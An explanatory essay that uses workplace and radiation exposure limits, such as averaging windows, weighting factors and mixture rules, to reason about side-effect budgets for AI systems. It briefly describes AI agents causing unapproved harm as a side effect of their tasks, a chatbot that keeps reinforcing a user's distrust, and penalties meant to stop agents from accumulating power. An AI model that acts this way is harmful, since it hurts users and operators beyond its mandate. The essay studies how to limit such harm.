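# What cumulative exposure limits in occupational and environmental health teach about side-effect budgets for AI

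## What are exposure limits, and what is a side-effect budget?

An exposure limit is a cap on how much of a harmful agent, such as a gas, a dust or radiation, a person may be exposed to over a stated time. Governments and employers use such limits mainly to prevent harms that develop slowly, from exposure that has no noticeable effect on any one day. The best-known limits for chemicals in workplace air are the threshold limit values (TLVs) set by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a scientific association whose list now covers more than 700 chemical substances and physical agents. For a chemical, the TLV is a concentration in air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift, that ACGIH believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day for a working lifetime without ill effects. ACGIH warns in its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* that these values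 "are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions".

A side-effect budget would apply the same idea to artificial intelligence by capping the total side effects that an AI system, its operator or a group of systems may cause in a stated period. Workplace limits go back to the 1880s, while AI researchers were suggesting a budget in 2016, so the health professions have had much longer to find out what goes wrong.

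### Hazard, exposure and dose

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Exposure is contact with a hazard, described by intensity and duration. Dose is the amount a person receives, or that amount weighted to track the harm. A sealed cylinder of carbon monoxide is a hazard, but nobody standing next to it is exposed to the gas until someone opens the valve.

Carbon monoxide also shows how exposure and dose can differ. The gas binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and doctors express the dose as the share of haemoglobin that the gas has taken up. The World Health Organization's air quality guidelines for Europe set the acceptable maximum at 2.5%. *Prevalence of hidden carbon monoxide poisoning in auto service workers* reproduces the WHO's table of exposures that produce this dose: 90 parts per million (ppm) for 15 minutes, 50 ppm for half an hour, 25 ppm for an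 hour, or 10 ppm for eight hours. Concentration multiplied by time is roughly the same for the three shorter exposures (1,350 to 1,500 ppm-minutes) but reaches 4,800 for the eight-hour one, because people breathe out much of the gas over a whole shift. The product therefore approximates dose fairly well over an hour but not over a day.

Acute harm comes soon after a large dose, as when a mechanic collapses in a closed garage with the engine running, while chronic harm comes after months or years of smaller doses. According to the same study of car mechanics, doctors have written a great deal about acute carbon monoxide poisoning but rarely about the chronic kind.

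Rules that judge one event at a time also fail to prevent chronic harm. Suppose a mine inspector could forbid any single breath that would make a miner ill. No single breath of silica dust does that, so the inspector would correctly allow each one, and after some years the miners would still have silicosis. Preventing this kind of harm requires a running total, so someone has to decide what to add up, over what period, and what limit to set.

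### A short history of limits

Britain first regulated workplace air without a numerical limit. The Factory Act of 1864 required factories to ventilate until gases and dusts were harmless, "as far as is practicable", but, as the British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Timeline* points out, nobody knew what level was harmless.

Max Gruber made the first attempt to set a numerical exposure limit, in Munich in 1883. *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), in the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia, reports that he kept two hens and twelve rabbits in known concentrations of carbon monoxide for up to 47 hours over three days. He then breathed the gas himself, at 210 and 240 ppm, for three hours on each of two consecutive days. He felt nothing, and concluded that the boundary of injury was probably 500 ppm and certainly no less than 200 ppm. The WHO guideline now allows less than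 half of the lower figure, for only 15 minutes.

K. B. Lehmann, another German scientist, began publishing experiments on industrial gases in 1886 and continued for fifty years. In 1912 Kobert published a table that sorted concentrations of 20 substances from "rapidly fatal" down to "only minimal symptoms". Most limits through the 1930s were based on rather short animal experiments, except those for dust. South Africa's 1916 limit for gold mines, 8.5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air, drew on the exposure of working miners, and the authorities later cut it to 5 million.

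In the United States, ACGIH set up a committee on exposure limits in 1941. A year later its members circulated a table of 63 substances with a note that nobody should read the figures as recommended safe concentrations. ACGIH adopted its first full list in 1946. It counts 148 limits on that list, while the ILO Encyclopaedia counts 131 gases, vapours, dusts, fumes and mists plus 13 mineral dusts. The name "threshold limit value" dates from 1956.

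The evidence behind these limits was thin. *The Past and Future of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Borak and Brosseau, 2015) examines the 1945 compilation by the industrial hygienist Warren Cook, which supplied most of the 1946 list and contained ten pages of technical documentation for 132 chemicals. For ethylene oxide, Cook had no long-term animal experiments and no published data on workers exposed to known concentrations, so he "arbitrarily suggested" 100 ppm. The formaldehyde limit of 10 ppm was based in good part on two researchers' brief exposure to 20 ppm, which made their eyes water. Borak and Brosseau conclude that these early limits aimed to prevent significant acute toxicity, the gross abnormalities that appear after fairly short exposures. People later relied on such limits for protection over a working lifetime.

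They also became law, which was never the intention. ACGIH had meant its values for trained hygienists who would use their own judgment, and the 1946 committee had insisted on revising them every year. But in 1968 the federal government wrote that year's list, about 400 chemicals, into its rules for public contractors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA, which adopted those rules as permissible exposure limits, the legal maximums for American workplaces. The trade magazine ISHN reports in *OSHA* (2015) that the agency adopted the limits in 1971 and that 95% of them had not changed since. OSHA describes many of them as "outdated and inadequate" and suggests that employers look at newer, non-binding values instead.

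All of these chemical limits assumed a threshold: a concentration that would injure no one, however often the exposure recurred. Radiation specialists could not assume that for cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice many countries follow, rebuilt its system around the difficulty in January 1977. ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) separated two kinds of harm:

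- Stochastic effects occur by chance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in NRC's *Stochastic effects*, gives cancer and genetic effects as the main examples. A larger dose makes the harm more probable but no more severe, and there is generally no threshold (specialists call the usual working assumption the linear no-threshold model).
- Non-stochastic effects, which specialists also call deterministic, get worse as the dose rises and do not appear below some threshold. Cataract is the example in NRC's *Non-stochastic effect*.

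A limit serves a different purpose in each case. ICRP's *Statement from the 1983 Meeting of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1984) says that limits should prevent non-stochastic effects and reduce stochastic ones "to an acceptable level". The Japanese translators of the 1977 recommendations remarked that the annual limit for uniform whole-body exposure stayed at 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) but its meaning changed a great deal. If cancer has no threshold, a worker who stays under 5 rem still runs some risk, and whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

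### Side effects of AI systems

In AI research, a side effect is a change a system causes that is not part of its intended task. The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot could damage.

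Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use a milder version. Their robot must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything relevant to speed but omits what happens to a rug under a heavy box, so the robot completes the task by the direct route and dirties the rug. They define negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and they focus on those that are not catastrophic.

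The rug example also helps explain why one might want a budget instead of a ban. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if the detour takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer a bit of dirt. Some side effects are unavoidable. The online textbook chapter *Social Impact* (artint.info) gives the example of an outdoor delivery robot that may have to run over ants. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment, or giving it a limited "budget" of impact. They also noted that someone must first define "change to the environment". If change is defined as distance from the starting state, the robot will also resist natural changes and changes that other people make.

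Side effects vary widely in severity. In their 2021 survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar conjecture that many are significant enough to need attention but too minor to justify taking the system out of service. Their example is a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. Exposure limits are most relevant to side effects like this, which are tolerable once but build up as they are repeated or as more systems cause them. Limits are much less useful for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, where even one occurrence is unacceptable.

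### Three cases of accumulating harm

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys its supplies through fifty AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unprotected risk in a trading day. The agents usually buy at different times and together stay well below that limit. Then an alert about a supplier's prices reaches all fifty at once, and each buys immediately because that makes sense for its own product line. Every order is within the $50,000 cap, but together they commit the company to a seven-figure sum that no one approved.

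Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, and have tried in simulation, a single shared account that blocks any order that would push the total past the limit. The account counts each order's residual loss rather than its face value. Residual loss is what remains after the company has undone or compensated for the action as far as it can, so a signed long-term contract adds a great deal to the total, while a cancelled draft order adds almost nothing.

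People who use a chatbot for hours a day are more like the worker in dusty air, because any effects accumulate in one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the replies keep confirming the same story and fit the user better as the system learns which explanations the user responds well to. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens with every chatbot.

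AI-generated content can change an environment that everyone shares. One machine-written product review or news summary makes little difference, but enough of them could affect what people find when they search and how much they trust it, including people who have never used an AI system. The closest comparison is a city's air, which many sources each pollute a little. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding externalities.

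### Why slow harms get less attention

In their October 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues at Arizona State University use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. Their central claim, the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, is that people underestimate such harms when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. In particular, they warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample.

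Part of their explanation is that some harms are easier to see than others. Anyone can picture a pandemic, and an investigator can copy a dangerous answer into a report, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves nothing comparable to copy. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. Measurement is harder too. A test of single outputs has a clear target, while researchers studying users have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of follow-up, and the average result may hide a subgroup that is doing badly.

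Li and colleagues take their precedents from social media. Every post in a feed can be permissible while the feed as a whole keeps showing someone a narrow range of opinion. In one study they cite, users whose expressions of moral outrage drew approval became more likely to express outrage later. In another, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. Li and colleagues use these findings as guides to what researchers should measure in chatbots, without assuming that the effects will be the same.

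Li and colleagues argue that safety work neglects slow harms, but they do not count how much work goes to each kind of risk. Saisubramanian and colleagues made a similar complaint in their 2021 survey, saying that discussion favoured catastrophic side effects over less severe ones that happen more often. Early workplace limits had much the same bias toward acute poisoning. Li and colleagues do not rank slow harms above existential threats or treat every change in a user as damage, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

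Accumulation, they write, is "more than a count of small failures", which complicates borrowing directly from toxicology. Repeating an answer can make it more believable, and details that a user disclosed separately can reveal far more once someone combines them. The same exchanges in a different order may lead to a different outcome, and a good later reply can repair the effect of a bad one. A budget that simply added up replies would miss all of these effects.

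## Can different harms be counted in one unit?

A running total needs a common unit, and different kinds of exposure don't come with one. A nuclear worker may breathe in plutonium dust, which irradiates the lungs from inside with alpha particles for decades, and later stand near a source of gamma rays, which pass through the whole body. Radiation protection specialists still add the two exposures together, in a quantity called effective dose, and compare the total with a single limit.

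### Effective dose

The calculation starts from absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram. Instruments can measure absorbed dose, but it is a poor measure of harm because a gray of alpha particles is much more likely to cause cancer than a gray of gamma rays, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others.

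Two sets of weights correct for this. The radiation weighting factor allows for the type of radiation. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP sets it at 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. The tissue weighting factor allows for the organ: 0.12 for the lungs, breast, stomach, colon and bone marrow, 0.04 for the thyroid and liver, 0.01 for the skin and brain, and so on through the body until the factors sum to 1. Effective dose, E, is the absorbed dose D for each tissue t and radiation type r, multiplied by both weights and added up:

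E = Σₜ wₜ Σᵣ wᵣ Dₜᵣ

The result is in sieverts (Sv). One sievert is 100 of the rem in older American rules.

Suppose a worker's lungs absorb 2 milligray (mGy) from inhaled alpha emitters, and the thyroid absorbs 10 mGy from radioactive iodine, whose beta and gamma radiation has a weight of 1. The lungs contribute 2 × 20 × 0.12 = 4.8 millisieverts (mSv) and the thyroid 10 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.4 mSv, for a total of 5.2 mSv. The lungs account for twelve times as much of the effective dose as the thyroid, although they absorbed only a fifth as much energy per kilogram. Under the limit, this worker's exposure counts the same as 5.2 mSv of gamma rays spread evenly over the whole body. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) gives a nominal lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert, which is roughly 1 in 4,000 for this dose.

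The US NRC adopted effective dose in 1991, fourteen years after ICRP recommended the approach, and describes it as the most significant technical change in that year's rules.

### What the weights depend on

The sum makes sense mainly because nearly all the harm it counts is of one kind. Cancer makes up about 96% of the harm used to set the tissue weights, and heritable disease makes up the rest.

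Scientists also had an unusually long record of what happens to people exposed to radiation, mostly from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Conceptual Basis of Radiation Detriment and Its Calculation Methodology* (Ban, 2022) lists cancer records from 1958 to 1998 as the source for most organs, and pooled studies of several exposed groups as the source for breast and thyroid cancer. Harrison and colleagues report that excess cancer in such studies generally rises roughly in a straight line from 50–100 mGy up to a few gray.

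Adding doses together depends on that line continuing down to small doses. If risk rose with the square of the dose, two doses of 5 mSv would together carry half the risk of a single dose of 10 mSv (25 + 25 against 100), and the total dose would be a poor measure of the risk.

Even with good data, somebody has to decide how a fatal leukaemia compares with a curable skin cancer. ICRP does this with a measure called detriment. Vaillant, Kai and Hauptmann, in *Radiation detriment calculation methodology*, set out the formula for each organ:

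D = R × [k + q(1 − k)] × l

R is the number of extra cases per 10,000 people per gray, k is the fraction of cases that are fatal, q is the weight of a non-fatal case relative to a fatal one, and l reflects how many years of cancer-free life a typical case takes away. Adjusting for these factors reduces skin cancer's 1,000 cases to a detriment of 4, because it rarely kills and ICRP gives the non-fatal cases almost no weight. The same adjustment raises bone marrow's 42 cases to a detriment of 61.5, because leukaemia is often fatal and tends to occur early.

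No experiment can determine the right value of q. ICRP calculates it from a minimum weight for non-fatal cancers, which it sets by judgment at 0.1 for most organs, 0.2 for the thyroid and zero for the skin. The thyroid's detriment is 12.7, but it would be about 9 if ICRP used the usual weight of 0.1.

ICRP then rounds the results into four groups. Lung and colon both get a weight of 0.12, although the detriment for lung is nearly twice as large. The judgments also change over time. According to Ban, ICRP counted serious hereditary effects in all future generations in 1991 but only those in the first two generations in 2007. ICRP's estimate of heritable risk also fell. Between 1991 and 2007, the weight for the gonads fell from 0.20 to 0.08 and the weight for the breast rose from 0.05 to 0.12, according to Radiopaedia. ICRP is now working on another revision and expects to send reviewers drafts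 on radiation weights and on the data behind detriment in 2027 (ICRP, 2026).

A sievert does not represent the same harm for every individual. Harrison and colleagues reproduce estimates that a uniform dose of gamma rays in a European and American population would cause 18.5 extra cancers per 100 people per gray among girls under ten, and 1.9 among men in their sixties. The weights average over both sexes and all ages because, Harrison and colleagues explain, ICRP wanted a practical and equitable system with the same criteria for every worker and every member of the public. They stress that anyone estimating a particular person's risk should go back to the organ doses. In a sensitivity analysis for ICRP, Zhang found that sex, age at exposure and the assumed fatality rate could each change detriment by a factor of two or more.

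This is still much better than having no common unit. Errors of a factor of two or even ten for some people are tolerable in a planning tool, as long as nobody treats its estimates as predictions about one person.

Effective dose also leaves out some radiation injuries. A narrow beam can burn a patch of skin while barely changing the whole-body total, so ICRP sets separate limits for the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye. It warns against using effective dose for these injuries, which occur only above a threshold dose, because the weights come from cancer data. Harrison and colleagues report that ICRP plans to express the separate limits in gray.

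### Adding up chemicals

Toxicologists use a measure similar to effective dose for dioxins, a family of persistent pollutants that act through the same receptor in cells. Each compound gets a toxic equivalency factor, its estimated potency relative to the most toxic member, TCDD. In the World Health Organization's 2005 list, TCDD has a factor of 1, a related furan (TCDF) has 0.1 and a heavily chlorinated dioxin (OCDD) has 0.0003. A food sample with 10 picograms of TCDD, 50 of TCDF and 1,000 of OCDD therefore contains 10 + 5 + 0.3 = 15.3 picograms of toxic equivalent. OCDD makes up 94% of the weight of these compounds but 2% of the toxic total.

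Most chemicals have no such shared mechanism, and for mixtures in workplace air OSHA uses a cruder rule. The employer divides the concentration (C) of each substance by its own limit (L) and adds the fractions, and the sum may not exceed 1:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ ≤ 1

OSHA's worked example has three substances, at 500 ppm against a limit of 1,000, 45 ppm against 200, and 40 ppm against 200. As fractions of their limits, these add up to 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.925, which is below 1, so the air complies. If the third substance rose to 60 ppm, the sum would be 1.025 and the air would not comply, even though no substance exceeded half its own limit.

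The mixture rule requires only the exposure limits, not potency data. But it treats half of one limit as equivalent to half of another, which is doubtful when some limits are based on evidence as weak as that for the early ethylene oxide and formaldehyde limits.

The rule can also be too strict. ACGIH recommends adding fractions for substances that have similar effects on the same organ or system. If a worker is exposed to 60% of the limit for a dust that scars the lungs and 60% of the limit for a solvent that damages the liver, the fractions add up to 1.2, but that doesn't show that either organ is at risk.

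Adding harms together is sometimes too lenient, because one exposure can make another more dangerous. The classic example is asbestos and smoking. *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) compared American insulation workers with other men. Compared with men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, non-smoking asbestos workers died of lung cancer at about 5 times the rate, smokers without asbestos exposure at about 11 times, and asbestos workers who smoked at about 53 times. Adding the two separate excesses would predict only about 15 times the rate for the last group. But a later study of insulators, by Markowitz and colleagues (2013), found that the combined effect was close to additive in men without asbestosis (scarring of the lungs by asbestos) and far above additive in men who had it.

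### Candidate units for AI

A side-effect budget would need a unit like the sievert, and the obvious test for one is that equal amounts should mean roughly equal harm. Effective dose, which is measured in sieverts, passes that test approximately for a population.

Tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies use to meter and bill their models, are the easiest unit to count, and many operators already cap them or the money they cost. But token counts measure side effects badly. In June 2026, tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* contrasted a 100-token command that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that affect nothing outside the model. A token cap limits waste, and it may indirectly limit how much an agent can do.

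Counting actions comes closer, since an agent that takes no action outside the model causes few direct side effects, though it may still affect the person reading its answers. A count works when the things counted are much alike. South Africa's gold mines could limit dust particles per cubic foot because one particle could reasonably be treated as equivalent to another. Emails to strangers might be similar enough too. An agent's actions in general vary too much, and the total also depends on how a programmer has grouped them. For example, deleting 10,000 records could count as one action or 10,000.

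As a remedy, the blog tianpan.co suggests a separate, weighted account for actions. It has four classes: free (reasoning and sandboxed reads), cheap (internal changes that the agent can undo), expensive (customer messages and payments), and one-way (actions that nobody can reverse, such as dispatching a courier). This resembles a radiation weighting factor, with reversibility in place of the type of radiation. However, the blog gives no numerical weights and no data for deriving them. ICRP can defend a factor of 20 for alpha particles with evidence from experiments and from people with lung and liver cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence for counting a payment as twenty draft emails.

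Hours of use would be a suitable unit for effects on people who talk to chatbots, as hours in a dusty room are for silicosis, but they measure exposure rather than dose. An hour of help with a spreadsheet and an hour of seeking comfort during a breakdown probably have little in common except their length, so researchers would need to know which features of use matter before assigning weights.

Severity-weighted incidents look more promising because they start from harm that has happened. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies failures of AI systems as low, medium, high or critical, and separately by how far they spread, from a single request to the general public. These are rankings, so they can't be added up, and the severity scale doesn't define how many medium incidents equal a critical one. A plain count is no better, because it would treat two of the paper's opening examples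 as equal. In one, an Air Canada chatbot gave one passenger false information about bereavement fares. In the other, errors in the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

A bigger problem is that many failures never trigger an alert. Among 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The sample is small and includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher. The total would also leave out standing harm, which by definition has no single incident to report.

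Residual loss, the unit in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared account, is the best of these when the harm is financial and falls on one company. A dollar the company can't recover from a cancelled contract is much like a dollar it can't recover from a mistaken shipment. The unit works much less well when harms fall on different people or aren't financial. Losing $500 may be trivial to the operator and ruinous to a customer, and a user's confidence in their own judgment has no market price.

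### Impact measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by collecting rewards. Between roughly 2018 and 2020, researchers in this field tried to avoid listing harms individually by proposing general measures of how much an agent changes its world, which designers could subtract from its reward.

Relative reachability, a measure from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares the situation after an action with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, and averages the losses. In a toy room, a vase is whole or broken and a robot stands on the left or the right, which makes four states. At first the robot can reach all four. After it breaks the vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5 (ignoring how long each journey takes). Moving to the other side of the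 room incurs no penalty, because the robot can go back.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/S) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is the total reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could expect if it took that action and then pursued the goal, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The designer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, and S rescales the penalty to suit the current state. Because of the absolute value, the penalty is the same for gaining ability as for losing it, which discourages an agent from accumulating power as well as from breaking things.

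An operator could add these penalties over a day and treat the sum as a dose in a simple case, where nothing in the world changes unless the agent acts and the penalties are not rescaled. Each penalty is then proportional to how far one action moved the agent's ability to pursue a goal. If that ability falls from 10 to 7 and then returns to 10, the penalties add up to 3 + 3 = 6, but the lasting change is zero. The sum can be larger than the lasting change but never smaller, so a cap on the sum also caps the lasting change.

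Both assumptions fail in real deployments. S varies from state to state, so a penalty of 0.1 in the morning and a penalty of 0.1 in the afternoon are in different units. And when other people and agents are also acting, comparisons with "doing nothing for one step" no longer add up to a comparison between the start and end of the day.

Even a sound sum would measure the agent's own options, which are only loosely related to anyone's welfare. In the toy room, a Ming vase and a jam jar both count as 0.5. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that relative reachability may also penalise beneficial side effects, because it ignores people's preferences. They add that all such measures are sensitive to the choice of baseline.

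One method avoids a common unit by ranking the objectives instead of adding them. This helps when, for example, the reward for pushing a box is in minutes and the penalty for a dirty rug is in cleaning costs. The agent first works out the best it can do on its task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of task performance, called slack. This reverses a side-effect budget, because the owner limits the loss in task performance but sets no cap on side effects.

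The two newer proposals described here, both from 2026, assign values to individual actions or classify them instead of defining a general measure of impact. This is less ambitious, but an operator can at least check whether the value assigned to a cancelled order is about right.

### One total or several?

The alternative to a single total is a vector, a list of budgets that each have their own unit and limit. An operator might have one for unrecoverable money, one for destroyed records and one for unsolicited messages. Nobody then has to decide how many emails equal a deleted file. Separate limits also stop a company from offsetting more leaks of private data with fewer billing errors, a trade few people would accept.

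With separate budgets, an operator could run at 90% of ten different limits and pass every test, a problem OSHA's mixture rule exists to address. Dividing the budgets more finely allows more total harm unless each limit is lowered to compensate. Separate budgets also make it hard to choose between two designs when one deletes fewer records and the other sends fewer messages. Combining the harms into a single figure settles such choices, but the weights hide a judgment about how much each harm matters.

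Health practice mostly combines some harms and keeps others apart. Radiation protection adds cancer risks across organs but sets separate limits for burns and cataracts. For regulatory purposes, ICRP recommends against adding a person's exposures at work to those from medical treatment, though both could be expressed in sieverts. ACGIH adds exposures to substances that affect the same organ in similar ways and judges others separately.

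The same arrangement looks most defensible for AI. Harms of the same kind to the same people could share a budget, with rough weights that the operator publishes and revises. Harms of different kinds would have separate budgets, because there are no records like those of the bomb survivors for working out how to weigh, say, lost data against lost sleep.

Some harms will make each other worse, and separate budgets for them could fail, as we would expect from the asbestos and smoking figures. For example, if a user reveals personal details in separate conversations, a limit on each conversation would not be enough, and the budget would have to cover the details in combination.

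## How does repeated exposure add up, and over what period should it be averaged?

For many chemicals, two exposures a month apart do less harm than both at once, because the body gets rid of much of the first before the second arrives. A running total counts both cases the same, even with a good unit. Regulators therefore choose an averaging window, a fixed or rolling period over which they total exposure. Common windows range from 15 minutes to five years, and which one is safe depends mainly on how quickly people recover.

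### Concentration and time

The oldest rule for combining intensity and duration comes from Fritz Haber, the German chemist who studied poison gases around the First World War. Haber's rule holds that concentration multiplied by time gives a constant for any particular effect:

C × t = k

If breathing 80 ppm of a gas for one hour kills half of a group of animals, 10 ppm for eight hours should do the same.

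Ten Berge, Zwart and Appelman (1986), in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*, checked this against the raw data from earlier inhalation experiments that had varied both concentration and time. The simple product did not always predict deaths well. A modified version often predicted them very well:

Cⁿ × t = k

The exponent n differs between chemicals, and was between 1 and 3 for most of those they analysed. When n is above 1, a short peak is worse than its share of the average suggests. If n is 2, one hour at 80 ppm has eight times the toxic load of eight hours at 10 ppm (6,400 against 800). If n is 3, it has 64 times the load. For the two loads to be equal, the exposure at 80 ppm could last only seven and a half minutes if n is 2, and less than a minute if n is 3.

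The value of n is often unknown. To be cautious, American committees that set emergency exposure levels then use n = 1 to calculate limits for exposures longer than the one tested, and n = 3 for shorter ones. If 10 ppm is tolerable for one hour, n = 1 gives a limit of 1.25 ppm for eight hours, while n = 3 would give 5 ppm.

Recovery is one reason for an exponent above 1. An exponent of about 2.3 would make the WHO's one-hour and eight-hour figures for carbon monoxide count as equal exposures, but only because people have longer to breathe the gas out over eight hours.

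### Body burden and half-life

It is often clearer to model recovery directly. Let B be the body burden, the amount of a substance in the body at a given moment. If a person takes in I units a day and gets rid of a fixed fraction k of the burden each day, then

dB/dt = I − kB

If the body takes in a substance at a constant rate I and clears a fraction k of what it holds per unit time, the burden B rises until the amount leaving equals the amount arriving, at B = I/k. The half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of what it holds, is 0.693/k.

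Suppose someone takes in one unit of a substance a day. If the half-life is one day, k is 0.693 and the burden settles near 1.4 units. If the half-life is 30 days, k is 0.0231 and the burden settles near 43 units, 30 times as much from the same daily intake. The burden reaches 90% of its final level after about 3.3 half-lives, which is a little over three days in the first case and 100 days in the second. At the end of a month-long trial of the second substance, the burden would be only half its final level.

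Now suppose the person takes the same weekly amount in one go.

| Half-life | One unit a day | Seven units once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | settles near 1.4 | jumps to 7.1, then falls to 0.1 |
| 30 days | settles near 43 | varies between 40 and 47 |
| No clearance | grows by 365 a year | grows by 365 a year |

With a half-life of one day, a weekly limit of seven units is a poor safeguard, since it allows a peak five times the level steady intake would produce. With a half-life of 30 days, the same weekly limit controls peaks well, and a daily limit would add almost nothing. But the weekly limit has to be based on the 43 units that eventually accumulate, not the seven that arrive in any one week.

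So an averaging window is safe only if its length suits the speed of recovery. Averaging over much longer than the half-life hides peaks, while averaging over a much shorter period hides build-up, unless whoever set the limit worked backwards from the final accumulated burden.

When nothing clears, k is zero and the burden never levels off, so there is no final burden to work back from. Even a tiny daily allowance eventually adds up to more than any fixed total. Cadmium comes close to this case, because its half-life in the kidneys is somewhere between ten and thirty years, a large part of a working life. For harms like these, a limit has to start from a lifetime total. A regulator can still divide that total into yearly or daily allowances, but their size depends on how many years of exposure the regulator assumes.

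### The eight-hour average, the short-term limit and the ceiling

Most workplace limits for chemicals are time-weighted averages (TWAs) over an eight-hour shift. The hygienist multiplies each concentration by the hours spent at it, adds the results and divides by eight. This is Haber's rule with n = 1, so an hour at 80 ppm counts the same as a whole shift at 10 ppm.

OSHA's limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, is 1 ppm as an eight-hour average. On its own, that would let a worker breathe 32 ppm for 15 minutes if the air was clean for the rest of the shift. OSHA therefore adds a short-term exposure limit of 5 ppm, averaged over any 15 minutes. The eight-hour limit is still needed, because without it a worker could spend the whole day just below 5 ppm and receive nearly five times the total it permits.

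Some substances act so fast that even 15 minutes is too long to average over. Hydrogen chloride, which burns the eyes and throat on contact, has a ceiling of 5 ppm, which its concentration may not exceed at any moment.

Under ACGIH's rules, exposures between the eight-hour value and the short-term value should also last no more than 15 minutes, occur no more than four times a day and come at least an hour apart. The hour between peaks gives the worker time to recover, which a limit on average exposure alone would not guarantee.

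The ordinary eight-hour limit also relies on recovery, since it assumes sixteen hours away from the substance. In 1975 the industrial hygienists Brief and Scala proposed a correction for longer shifts that accounts for both the extra exposure and the lost recovery time. For a shift of h hours, they multiply the limit by (8/h) × (24 − h)/16. A twelve-hour shift gives 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5, so the permitted concentration is halved. Counting only the extra hours would reduce it by a third.

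### Noise

Two American agencies calculate different exposures for the same day of noise because they use different formulas. OSHA sets the legal limit, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, recommends a stricter one.

OSHA and NIOSH both express noise exposure as a percentage of a permitted daily dose. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation* gives the formula for a constant level as D = 100 × C/T, where C is the hours worked and T is the hours allowed at that level. When the level changes during the day, the employer adds up C/T for each level. The agencies set T differently. OSHA allows eight hours at 90 dBA (decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear) and halves the time for every 5 dB above that, an increment called the exchange rate. NIOSH starts from eight hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 dB.

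Suppose a worker spends four hours at 95 dBA and four in quiet. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *Allowable Exposure Time* gives OSHA's formula for the allowed hours as T = 8/2^((L−90)/5), where L is the sound level in dBA. At 95 dBA, T is four hours, so the worker's dose is 100% and the day is legal. NIOSH's formula, T = 8/2^((L−85)/3), allows only about 48 minutes at that level, so the dose is 504%.

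Neither difference alone explains the gap. Lowering the starting level to 85 dBA but keeping the 5 dB step would give 200%, while keeping 90 dBA and changing the step to 3 dB would give 159%.

A 3 dB step applies Haber's rule to sound. Sound energy doubles with every 3 dB, so halving the exposure time keeps the total energy constant. With a 5 dB step, the energy more than triples while the time only halves, so OSHA permits more total energy the louder the noise is. The traditional justification is that workplace noise tends to be intermittent and the ear recovers somewhat in the gaps. But the formula makes the same allowance for continuous noise.

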